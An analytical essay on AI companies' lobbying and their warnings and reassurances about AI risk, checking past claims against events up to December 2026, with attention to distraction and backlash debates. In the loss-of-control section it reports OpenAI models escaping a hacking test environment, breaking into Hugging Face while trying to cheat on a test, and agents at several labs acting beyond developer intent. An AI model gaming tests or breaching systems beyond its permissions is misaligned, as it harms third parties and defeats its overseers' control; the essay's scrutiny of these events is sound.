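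Anthropic's prospectus, published ten days after the leak, strengthens the critics' case by stating that the company's ability to measure alignment may decline. Evaluators may then struggle to show that a model is about to escape control, and without such evidence the government could not block it on that ground. The draft's list of dangers is also narrow. The government could not block a model for discrimination or bad medical advice, however many people it affected.

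There is a reasonable case for a high threshold because officials could abuse a power to ban products, and Anthropic has faced some official hostility. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but in September an appeals panel upheld its designation as a security risk. A company in this position might well want a judge to review any ban, but that would not explain why the damage has to be imminent or why Congress should override the states.

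Anthropic defended the draft, and a spokesperson told Politico that it reflected proposals the company had advocated to federal and state lawmakers since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Some of Amodei's newer ideas, he said, were not ready for legislation. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a starting point. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

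If the spokesperson's account is right, Anthropic asked for much the same thing in private as in public. In that case, critics have better grounds to object to the policy itself, and to question whether it fits the company's warnings, than to accuse the company of secrecy.

None of this shows that a lab has changed a law. Anthropic's draft was only a proposal, and the company began to retreat from part of it within days of the leak. De and colleagues cite reports that European leaders have repeated companies' talking points on AI, but a politician may repeat an argument because it is sound or popular. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare each version of a bill with what companies requested, and find out whether legislators who met lobbyists changed their positions more than similar legislators who did not. The leak makes part of this easier, because anyone can now check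 whether the draft's wording appears in later versions of the FRONTIER Act.

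## Which AI risks did developers dismiss, and what happened?

In 2026, Anthropic warned investors about extinction, but other prominent figures in the industry had spent years telling the public not to worry about it. Enough time has passed to check some of their statements against events, along with some of the industry's reassurances about chatbots and electricity. Developers have also issued warnings, and several of the harms they warned about mostly did not occur. A reassurance or a warning may concern how likely a harm is, how serious it would be, whether anyone can prevent it, or whether it deserves attention.

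### Loss of control

In February 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng, who was building AI systems at the Chinese search company Baidu, about fears that AI could wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated worse than people. Ng was more worried about jobs, and in 2017 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the problem of job losses.

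Ng was saying both that the danger was remote and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. About sixteen months later, in June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which contradicted the second claim by listing problems that engineers could already study. One was that a system might get a high score without doing the task its designers intended.

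Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that talk of an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous" (Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*). He expected human-level AI to take years or even decades. He also argued that the danger was preventable: "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it" (Verdict).

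The same month, Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm a16z, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology" (Andreessen, 2023). He argued that a machine has no goals of its own and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

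The incident contradicts Andreessen's claim that people control AI like any other technology, because the people who owned these models did not control them that weekend. The models did not need to come alive for this to happen. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that they were trying to cheat on a test, which is close to what the 2016 paper had described.

LeCun, who has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, did not change his view. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called incidents like this one "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. His criticism has some support from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety contractor, who told Booth that such environments are notoriously insecure and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect from the internet.

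LeCun's argument in 2023 relied on developers noticing that a system was unsafe and then not building it, but preventable accidents can still happen. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", and that staff tried to patch each one. *Halloween 2026* (2026), in Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, reported that agents tested by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all acted beyond their developers' intent since the spring.

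Outsiders cannot tell how common such incidents are. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI disclosed the July break-in voluntarily.

### What the break-in shows about extinction

The break-in shows that a leading lab can fail to contain its models, and that the models can take serious actions nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, the immediate damage was limited, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to hurt anyone. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to find a way to kill billions of people and keep operating while governments and companies tried to stop it. The incident did not test either ability,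 nor does it show that future systems will lack them.

This helps explain why people could learn about the same event and still disagree. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10 percent within a decade (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

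Suppose an incident like the one in July is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. Someone who started with Ng's estimate should raise it to two in 10 million. Someone who started at 10 percent should move to about 18 percent, because odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly a million, even though both people took the evidence seriously.

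Ng's and Hubinger's starting numbers are judgements about how AI works, not estimates from a track record. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million centuries without an extinction to show that the risk is below one in 10 million per century.

Some dismissals in 2026 were even more categorical. In September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 (Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also called fears of extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). But he accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate and wanted companies to assign more engineers to it. In November Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said the risk of extinction was close to zero and closed development was more worrying (环球网 (2026),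 *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”几乎为零 封闭开发模式更值得警惕*).

Nvidia sells chips to the companies building AI, and Hugging Face depends on developers sharing their models openly, so both men were defending their businesses. They may still be right. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, also rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that the constant focus on this idea has made AI's existing harms worse. Huang's figure of zero is still hard to defend, because no evidence could justify complete certainty about a technology that changes this quickly.

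Some of that autumn's warnings will be easier to check. According to Franzen, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He claimed only that this could happen, but if nothing like it seems possible by September 2027, he will have been wrong about the timing.

### Chatbots and mental health

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Thirteen days later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

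That number does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis. OpenAI can, however, control how the chatbot responds to them. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that its updated model behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version.

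This supports Altman if "mitigate" means "reduce", but not the impression that OpenAI had dealt with the problem, because the model still fell short in about one in eleven conversations on OpenAI's own test. Multiplying that share by 1.2 million would probably overstate the failures in ordinary use, because OpenAI had picked conversations in which the model was likely to fail. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer, and an outside researcher would need access to real conversations to check the result.

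Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In a November court filing, OpenAI argued that the harm was due at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It said that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

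Those facts matter to how a court divides the blame, but "unforeseeable" poorly describes a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. In March 2025, weeks before Adam Raine died, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on people's emotional use of ChatGPT, including an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This does not establish what the company knew when he died in April. If it did know, the repeated advice to seek help would be a weaker defence, because OpenAI would have been relying on a safeguard that it expected to become less reliable.

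State governments have since made broader accusations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

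These are allegations, and lawyers choose the worst conversations they can find. But, as in the cases against Meta, the states do not have to show that ChatGPT harms its average user. To defend itself effectively, OpenAI would therefore have to address what it told parents and what it knew about users in crisis.

### Energy and water

Altman also tried to answer concerns about the resources AI consumes. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and about one-fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. He did not explain how OpenAI had calculated these figures or which kinds of query they included. That August, Google reported similar figures for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water (about five drops), and explained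 its method in a technical paper.

These figures are plausible. In February 2025, the research group Epoch AI had independently estimated that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. A widely repeated estimate from 2023 was about 3 watt-hours, so some critics had been citing a number that was probably much too high by 2025. People have little reason to feel guilty about the energy used by an ordinary chatbot query.

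OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, these prompts would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 310 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for roughly 30,000 American homes. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 percent of all electricity. ChatGPT's text replies would account for less than 0.1 percent of the data centres' use.

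Critics, however, were usually asking about total demand, which the agency expected to more than double by 2030. A figure for one text query leaves out the electricity used to train models. It may also leave out the most demanding uses, such as generating video or running agents for hours. Even if these uses are included, they barely affect a median. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long task uses 100 watt-hours, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.24, about five times as high.

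A company can report large efficiency gains per prompt while its total energy use rises. If the energy per query halves while the number of queries quadruples, total use doubles. Google reported that the energy for its median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, yet its data centres used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, although not all of that growth came from AI.

Worldwide totals for electricity and water use don't show the effect on residents whose local grid has to supply a new data centre, or whose town shares a river with one. Google's water figure covered cooling at its data centres but left out the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. A company that wanted to inform these residents would publish each site's annual electricity and water use, and what it expects the site to need in five years.

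### Alarms that outran events

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but held back the largest version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

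The delay in releasing GPT-2 is unlikely to explain why so little went wrong. Two graduate students had built and released a model of similar size in August, and no wave of abuse followed, even after OpenAI released its own. OpenAI had been more tentative than the headlines about a model "too dangerous to release", and had described its decision as an experiment, but the damage it had worried about did not occur. People later used more capable models for propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its tools, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

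Many people expected AI to do more damage in the 2024 elections. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that models able to persuade voters and spread disinformation were "a significant area of concern" with an election coming the next year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. That month New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

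Deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, circulated in 2024 but did not overwhelm that year's elections. In December, Meta's Nick Clegg said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation the company's fact-checkers rated around major elections. Meta had an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers see only part of what people post. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases, such as when campaigns used AI to translate speeches. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

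Deepfakes may still have changed some votes. As with the false stories of 2016, an effect too small for researchers to detect could decide a very close election. But the predicted flood of convincing fakes did not come in 2024, perhaps because propagandists had never lacked false material and still had to find an audience willing to believe it.

Amodei's warning about biological weapons had a clearer deadline. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, AI systems might be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" and so enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) came close to testing this. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on biology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

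The AI models made no significant difference to how many participants completed the core tasks. The completion rate was 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it. Only about nine people finished across both groups, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When the researchers combined the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

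The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It did not test trained biologists or the stronger models released since, and completing laboratory exercises falls far short of carrying out an attack. It also shows that a model's score on written biology questions is a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help. Developers had often relied on such tests when they warned about biological weapons. Amodei's forecast was too early for the people in the trial, but nobody has ruled out that it will come true later.

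### Cyberattacks

Warnings about hacking have held up better. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, saying it was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really improved, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

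Attacks then rose sharply in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier rate. Investigators suspect that attackers used AI in many of these breaches, but nobody has established how many.

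The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, so restricting one powerful model could not have prevented the rise in attacks.

Hacking may differ from biology and elections because software can do more of the work. A model can attack thousands of networks at little cost, and the attacker profits if only a few attempts succeed. A novice in a laboratory still has to handle the materials, and a propagandist still has to persuade somebody. If so, AI's success in one field is weak evidence of when it will become dangerous in another. More capable robots or better laboratory automation could also increase the risk in biology.

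The table gives the position in December 2026. "Open" means that the evidence cannot yet settle the claim.

| Statement | What it claimed | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissals** | | | |
| Ng, Baidu, 2015: like overpopulation on Mars | Remote, and a distraction | Agents from four companies acted beyond their developers' intent in 2026 | Wrong about when control would become a practical problem; extinction open |
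| LeCun, Meta, 2023: "you just don't build it" | Preventable | Labs kept building models that had escaped test environments | Perhaps preventable, but not prevented |
| Andreessen, a16z, 2023: people control AI | Will not happen | Break-in at Hugging Face | Wrong about control; extinction open |
| Altman, OpenAI, June 2025: 0.34 watt-hours per query | Little harm | Similar outside estimate; total demand still rising | Plausible per query, but no answer about the total |
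| Altman, OpenAI, October 2025: mental health problems mitigated | Preventable | Better test results; nine state lawsuits in 2026 | Improvement likely; size of the remaining harm open |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "unforeseeable use" | User responsible | It had already studied emotional use | Doubtful; share of blame open |
| Huang, Nvidia, 2026: "0% chance" in 2030 | Will not happen | None yet | Open, but too certain |
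| **Alarms** | | | |
| OpenAI, 2019: GPT-2 could be misused | Serious misuse likely | No strong evidence of misuse by full release | Outran events |
| Altman, OpenAI, 2023: AI and the 2024 election | Serious disinformation likely | Few deceptive deepfakes, most of them replaceable by cheap fakes | Outran events in 2024 |
| Amodei, Anthropic, 2023: biological attacks in two to three years | Many more people able to attack | No significant benefit to 153 novices | Too early for novices in mid-2025; later models open |
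| Anthropic, April 2026: a leap in hacking ability | Serious attacks likely | Sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn | Right about the direction; AI's share of the damage open |

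## Are the labs' warnings of extinction themselves a way of changing the subject?

Frontier AI labs have publicly warned that their technology might kill everyone, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product killed people. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and other public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

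Critics on both the left and the right suspect that the labs' warnings of extinction are a way of changing the subject. They say the warnings advertise the product's power, distract from harm that AI already causes, or help the largest labs win rules that shut out competitors. Each accusation calls for different evidence. If the warnings work as advertising, they should attract customers or investors. If they distract, attention to other harms should fall. If they help a lab win self-serving rules, those rules should burden competitors more than the lab that asked for them.

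### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

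Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Labs would continue to train models but take more time to make each one safe. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* reported that the heads of other large AI companies had added their support (Gibson, 2026).

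Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made many people wonder about their motives.

### Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who often writes about AI, called all three accusations "clearly false". Alexander pointed out that in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he was already discussing how superintelligence might destroy humanity. A 62-page record of that conversation survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

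Alexander also argued that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The wording covers more than extinction, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. But a wish to raise Anthropic's share price does not easily explain the result. Some former employees have also accepted a financial risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

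Alexander is less convincing when he lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the independent experts, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Hinton left so that he could speak freely, which suggests he is sincere but does not make him an outsider.

This evidence makes it unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell software, but it reveals less about other executives' motives. The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but does not say the same of Sam Altman or Elon Musk (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

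Several critics argue that the warnings benefit the labs whether or not anyone intends it, so showing that the labs are sincere would not answer them. Someone who thinks AI could destroy the world usually also thinks it could transform the world, which is a good reason to start an AI company. The same belief in AI's power may therefore lead the labs both to warn about it and to promote it.

### Do the warnings work as advertising?

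Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that investors will pay enormous sums only for an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. A technology capable of that, he adds, could surely also answer work emails. He accepts that the risk may be real, and writes that a warning "can be *both* alarmist and advertising".

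Amodei's essay gives this argument some support. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and then discusses the dangers. A reader who accepts both the prediction and the warnings will conclude that Anthropic makes something extraordinary.

But a warning can hurt the company that gives it. Suppose a lab's warning convinces investors that its technology is powerful, and the company would then be worth 20 percent more if governments left it alone. If the same warning creates a 25 percent chance that governments ban the product and make the company worthless, the company's expected value falls by 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument needs evidence about what investors and customers do.

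Serazio offers little evidence that labs use warnings of extinction as marketing. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If labs thought that fear of extinction sold software, one might expect to see it in their advertisements. AI shares also fell in the days around Amodei's essay, although share prices move for many reasons. Anthropic's successful share sale in November does not show that its warnings attracted investors.

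*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at the same question over a longer period. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction became more common. The paper found no evidence that the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the argument does not depend on trusting him.

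### Do they distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the most detailed case that the labs' warnings of extinction are a distraction. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, he contrasts the tobacco industry's calls for more research with AI executives' talk of future catastrophe. In March 2023 Musk and others called for a pause in training new language models, but none of the executives who signed paused their own work. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law dealing with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of extinction made those problems seem small and the labs seem like the only people able to control their creations. He doubts that executives planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks it more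 likely that they noticed the story worked.

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept two days after Amodei's essay, made a similar argument. Whatever the executives believe, Lennard wrote, extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

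Her examples also count against her conclusion. The extinction statement was more than three years old by then, and it had not stopped people from organising against data centres or school boards from banning chatbots. A month after her article, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to its users. Public concern about present harms might have grown faster without the warnings, but testing this would require comparing people who heard them with similar people who did not.

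### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, made that comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain.

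They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second saw five about present harms, the third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

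Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, after allowing for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

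| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
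| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though only one of those increases was significant. Had the headlines distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. The one that did fall was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but this result narrowly missed significance and did not recur in Study 3. Judging from the Study 3 figures, the effect plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a large distracting effect is unlikely. The fall in Study 2 may still not have been pure chance, because the two studies differed in design. Each participant in Study 2 rated only one statement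 of each kind, and half of the participants were British.

People in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

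The experiments have important limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard about extinction for years. They also rated each risk separately, so they could give both job losses and extinction a nine, whereas newspapers have limited space to cover both. The impact ratings are also hard to take literally. Participants thought existential risks would be about as significant as immediate ones if they occurred, but most people, if asked directly, would presumably say that human extinction is worse than biased hiring software.

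### Legislators and funders

The experiments measured ordinary people's concern, while many critics worry about the effect on governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts the Zurich result as evidence about individuals but considers the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators an open question.

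*Big bang, low bar* recalls that politicians discussed extinction in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Kayser-Bril notes that earlier official documents, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

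This shows that the industry's language reached the top of the Commission, but it is weaker evidence that the language displaced other concerns. Models had improved greatly since 2021, which gave officials an independent reason to revise their list of risks. The European Union also adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules on present-day uses such as software that screens job applicants. At least some legislators had heard both the warnings and the objection to them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee in Britain called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

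A better test would compare how much time committees spent on each kind of harm before and after prominent warnings, and track what happened to bills on discrimination or privacy. To measure the effect on funding, researchers would need to know what donors would have supported otherwise. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who might have given it to global health charities, in which case their donations took nothing from work on biased algorithms.

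### Do they win favourable rules?

In *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Stan (2026) reports that President Trump put the third accusation as a question, asking why the bosses of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. Karpf makes the accusation more fully, arguing that Amodei consistently supports regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making every lab adopt the testing that Anthropic already does. A coordinated slowdown also protects the lead of a company that is ahead. Amodei wrote that pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

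Karpf's most practical objection concerns the embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. If evaluators at Anthropic earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, Karpf expects many of them to apply for jobs there. If the company's own backers match the engineers' pay, the evaluators will not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

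These are good reasons to want evaluators whom the government appoints and pays. But they suggest that Amodei's proposal is too weak, whereas a rule designed to shut out competitors would have to be demanding. Karpf also says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but in the essay Amodei asks governments to require other labs to accept evaluators. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, also proposed fairly light rules. A small competitor might still find such rules expensive if the law covered it, since an evaluation costs a small company as much as a large one.

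Amodei has since asked for more in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His principles for legislation include mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A speed limit would restrict Anthropic at least as much as a competitor that has automated less of its research, but it would also make it harder for that competitor to catch up. Anthropic's lobbying on the details will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

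### The backlash

The warnings also provoked a campaign against the people giving them. On 14 September Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He also said efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

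Other officials attacked effective altruism, a movement founded by Oxford philosophers that studies how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its followers work on AI safety, some at the labs. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared safety researchers to a "censorship industry". It also criticised METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named in his essay, partly because its chief executive had supported open borders, though that view has no bearing on whether METR tests models competently.

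Johnston (2026) tried to trace who was promoting these arguments in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. The most active accounts included the White House, Marc Andreessen's firm a16z, and political groups with ties to the AI industry, such as Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict regulation.

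Johnston founded a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He acknowledges, though, that safety groups are also well funded and that some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry. His data show that people with money at stake helped to spread the backlash, but not that anyone coordinated it, because a post that 173 million people have viewed will draw many responses at once anyway. He also searched for accounts that attacked AI safety, so his sample cannot show what share of all the criticism came from the industry.

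It is not clear that the campaign persuaded the public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll cannot show whether the attacks raised or lowered that percentage.

### Who pays for the warnings?

Critics of the safety movement also point to its funding. In the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, Wang (2026) investigated an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of American labs asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. The letter acknowledged organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang's article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, connects both to effective altruism through their leaders or donors.

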